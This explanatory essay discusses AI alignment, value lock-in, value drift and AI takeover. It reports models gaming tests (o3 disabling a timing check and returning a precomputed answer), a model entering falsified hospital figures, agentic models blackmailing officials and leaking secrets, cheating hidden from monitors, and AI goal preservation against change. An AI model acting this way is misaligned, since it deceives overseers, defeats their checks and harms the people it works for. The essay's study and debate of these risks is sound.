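The battery-making AI is imaginary, but there are milder real cases of a model that can identify what people want and does something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tests. In one test, it was supposed to write fast code. Instead, it found the answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timing check. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user intended, and it answered no every time.

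Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the task supposedly helped scientists with research that had real-world consequences. Across METR's main set of tasks it cheated in 0.7 percent of runs, though on one task from another set it eventually cheated in every run. METR notes that o3 might have treated the tests as a game in which unusual solutions were allowed.

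A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) put its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

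*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what models judged to be right with what they did. In one of 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. OLMo-3, a small model, said Dana should enter the true figure. When it played Dana in a separate conversation, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

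OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks. The model could reason before it judged but had to act at once, which might explain part of the gap between its judgments and its actions. It can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was smaller when the scenario put Dana under no pressure.

Two of the five models in the study had this gap, and the other three showed no sign of it. One model with the gap and one without it were built from the same Llama 3.1 model and differed only in their later training, so learning from human text didn't determine whether a model acted on its own judgement. The gap narrowed when models reasoned about the stakes first, but two models also became more likely to obey a written rule when doing so would harm someone.

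Models with more freedom have done worse things. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models control of email in a fictional company. Models from every developer in the experiment sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets, even though they did well on ordinary safety tests.

This evidence is enough to reject the idea that an AI will act on human values simply because it has learned them. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would have goals as alien as making batteries regardless of the consequences. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known case of a system pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation comes close to what a catastrophe would require. Many students cheat on tests too. If later training can remove the gap between judgement and action in small models, it might do so in larger ones.

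Checking whether it had worked would be much harder. METR warns that punishing the cheating a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that an internal model built for long tasks had failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. A dominant AI would be in a situation that no test can fully reproduce, because nobody could stop it. Even years of good behavior might not show whether it had good values or was behaving well because people were watching.

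### One AI and value lock-in

The main risk under one dominant AI is value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it. Human rulers have tried to lock in their values, but they die, their heirs disagree with them, and their officials reinterpret their orders, all of which an AI might avoid.

It would also have a reason to keep its goals. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. If the battery-making AI considered changing itself to love poetry, it would predict fewer batteries and reject the change. Mazeika and colleagues found a faint sign of this in today's models. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though this doesn't mean they would resist retraining.

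Computers can copy a set of goals exactly and repair damaged copies. Suppose an AI keeps nine copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in a given year, and restores any copy that disagrees with the majority. The chance that five or more would be corrupted in the same year, defeating this check, is about one in 80 million.

Copying an AI's goals exactly doesn't fully preserve them, because the words that state them can come to mean something else. An AI that must protect "persons" has to decide whether the word covers uploaded minds, and its answer may change as it learns more. Courts similarly reinterpret constitutions that nobody has amended. This is one reason to doubt, as Tomasik does, that complex systems can keep their goals fixed.

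Whether lock-in is good or bad depends mostly on whose values the AI has. If it has a cruel group's values, no revolution or succession crisis would ever remove them. Lock-in could be bad even if the values are decent. Soares and Yudkowsky, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, call a civilisation stuck forever with the values of the twenty-first century "outright dystopian". They ask readers to imagine that people had frozen morality thousands of years ago.

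In the best case, the AI would lock in very little. It might prevent murder, slavery and seizures of power, and otherwise let people argue and change their minds. People could then spend a thousand years on a hard moral question without worrying that a less scrupulous rival would overtake them. But somebody would have to build the AI correctly the first time, and whoever controlled it would have to give up the chance to impose their own views.

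### Many AIs and value drift

If many AIs share power, the main risk is value drift, a gradual change in the governing values that nobody chooses. Competition can cause it by favoring AIs that devote the fewest resources to anything except growth. AIs might also change their own goals for sensible reasons. Bostrom suggests that an AI could adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let others inspect its goals, because they would then offer it better deals. It might also delete part of its goals if storing that part used more resources than it was worth. For example, an AI that ran mines beyond Neptune, where no people lived, could delete its concern for humans and then lack that concern when it met some a century later.

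Small changes in values add up over generations. If each new generation of AIs replaced 5 percent of the values it inherited, less than half of the original values would remain after 14 generations.

The strongest argument for having many AIs is that no single mistake would be final. A way of life that one power suppressed could survive under another, much as Dutch printers once published books that the French authorities had banned. Gradual changes in values can also be improvements, as most people now think the abolition of slavery was. And some AIs might keep human values because they worked for humans or traded with them.

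Whether one AI or many would be better for human values depends partly on what someone cares about most. Having many AIs doesn't change the average share of resources that decent values would govern, but it makes it more likely that at least one AI holds them, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope. Someone who mainly wants human values to survive should therefore prefer many AIs. But having many also makes it more likely that at least one holds terrible values. If each AI has a 1 percent chance of enjoying cruelty, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 18 percent, so someone who mainly fears that a torturer will control even one asteroid should prefer a single AI.

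The choice would matter less if advanced models grew more alike, as Mazeika's results suggest they might.

### Recovering values from records

Human values could still be recoverable from an archive even if nobody in power shared them. This would involve separating what people wanted from what they believed, correcting the beliefs, and working out what they would then want. If the doctors who once bled patients with fevers wanted them to recover and thought bleeding helped, better information would have led them to want a different treatment. A reader of the Oxford essay gives a simpler example, in which someone wants to drink from a glass they think contains gin, then learns that it contains petrol.

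An AI could estimate what a person would want if they had no false beliefs and had thought for much longer. In Yudkowsky's version of this idea, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would act on the wishes that people would share under those conditions.

The records might support several answers about what a person valued. A man who never left his village may have loved it, feared travel or lacked the fare. Most people in history left no writing, so an archive would overrepresent those who did. The values an AI inferred could also depend on the order in which it corrected a person's beliefs, and better information might make some people disagree more.

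In a much simpler approach, Mazeika and colleagues used American census data to create profiles of imaginary citizens, simulated their preferences, and trained a language model to match them. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside the training data. Developers can evidently move a model's preferences towards those of a chosen group, though the simulated preferences may differ from those of real citizens.

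Someone with power would also have to want to recover human values. The battery-making AI might work out exactly what humanity would have wanted and use the answer only to predict how aliens bargain. An AI would have a reason to act on the answer if its developers had told it to do what people would want on reflection and left the details for later. Bostrom also mentions agents with goals about their own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. Such an AI might study human records to learn how.

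In each of these cases, some respect for human values has already survived in whoever recovers them. An archive is therefore much better protection against forgetting human values than against not caring about them. Having many AIs makes it more likely that at least one would care, but that AI could apply the recovered values only in its own territory.

### Whether a future with other values could be good

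Some people in AI don't think the loss of human control would be a tragedy. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training that many AI systems use, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

Soares and Yudkowsky say they care about minds of every kind and would welcome a future full of strange ones. They oppose handing the future to a superintelligence because they expect it to destroy that variety. It might not be conscious, and even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Since most possible minds don't value diversity, one that took all the resources would prevent every other civilisation in its region from existing.

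Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that kills everyone and then fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two shows are alike, so the result is extremely complex, but nobody is there to watch or enjoy them.

Some utilitarians are less pessimistic. If only happy experiences or satisfied preferences matter, an AI that enjoys making paperclips could have as worthwhile a life as a person who collects watches. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, so it might be common among complex minds. AIs trained on human text would probably share many human ideas about what is valuable. And humans aren't especially devoted to creating happiness, since they breed billions of animals for meat and spend most of their money on themselves.

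For example, suppose humans would use 5 percent of the Sun's energy for happy lives and the rest for things that nobody experiences. An AI with other goals might create no happy lives on purpose, but if 10 percent of the energy ran machinery that happened to be conscious and content, its future would contain twice as much happiness. If the same machinery suffered, the future would be worse than an empty one. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, so the utilitarian argument is a reason for uncertainty more than a reason to welcome a takeover. It also doesn't answer the objection that people alive today don't want to die.

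The writer Scott Alexander takes a position between these two in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art we couldn't understand, and remember humans fondly. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases all human records because they contain useful atoms. He expects something in between, and would judge it by whether the AIs were conscious, were separate individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy beyond what their goals required.

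Alexander doesn't expect humans to avoid the question by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. Now the human adds nothing, and he expects the human part of a merged mind to end up adding nothing too.

Even if the AIs met all his conditions, Alexander would object to their killing us. He imagines an alien fleet coming to exterminate humanity and take Earth's resources. The aliens may be conscious and more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Page would side with the humans. Alexander would be most willing to accept successors that didn't replace us by force. By that standard, a soft takeoff in which people gradually chose to have fewer children might be acceptable, but a hard takeoff that killed everyone would not be, even if both led to the same civilisation a thousand years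 later.
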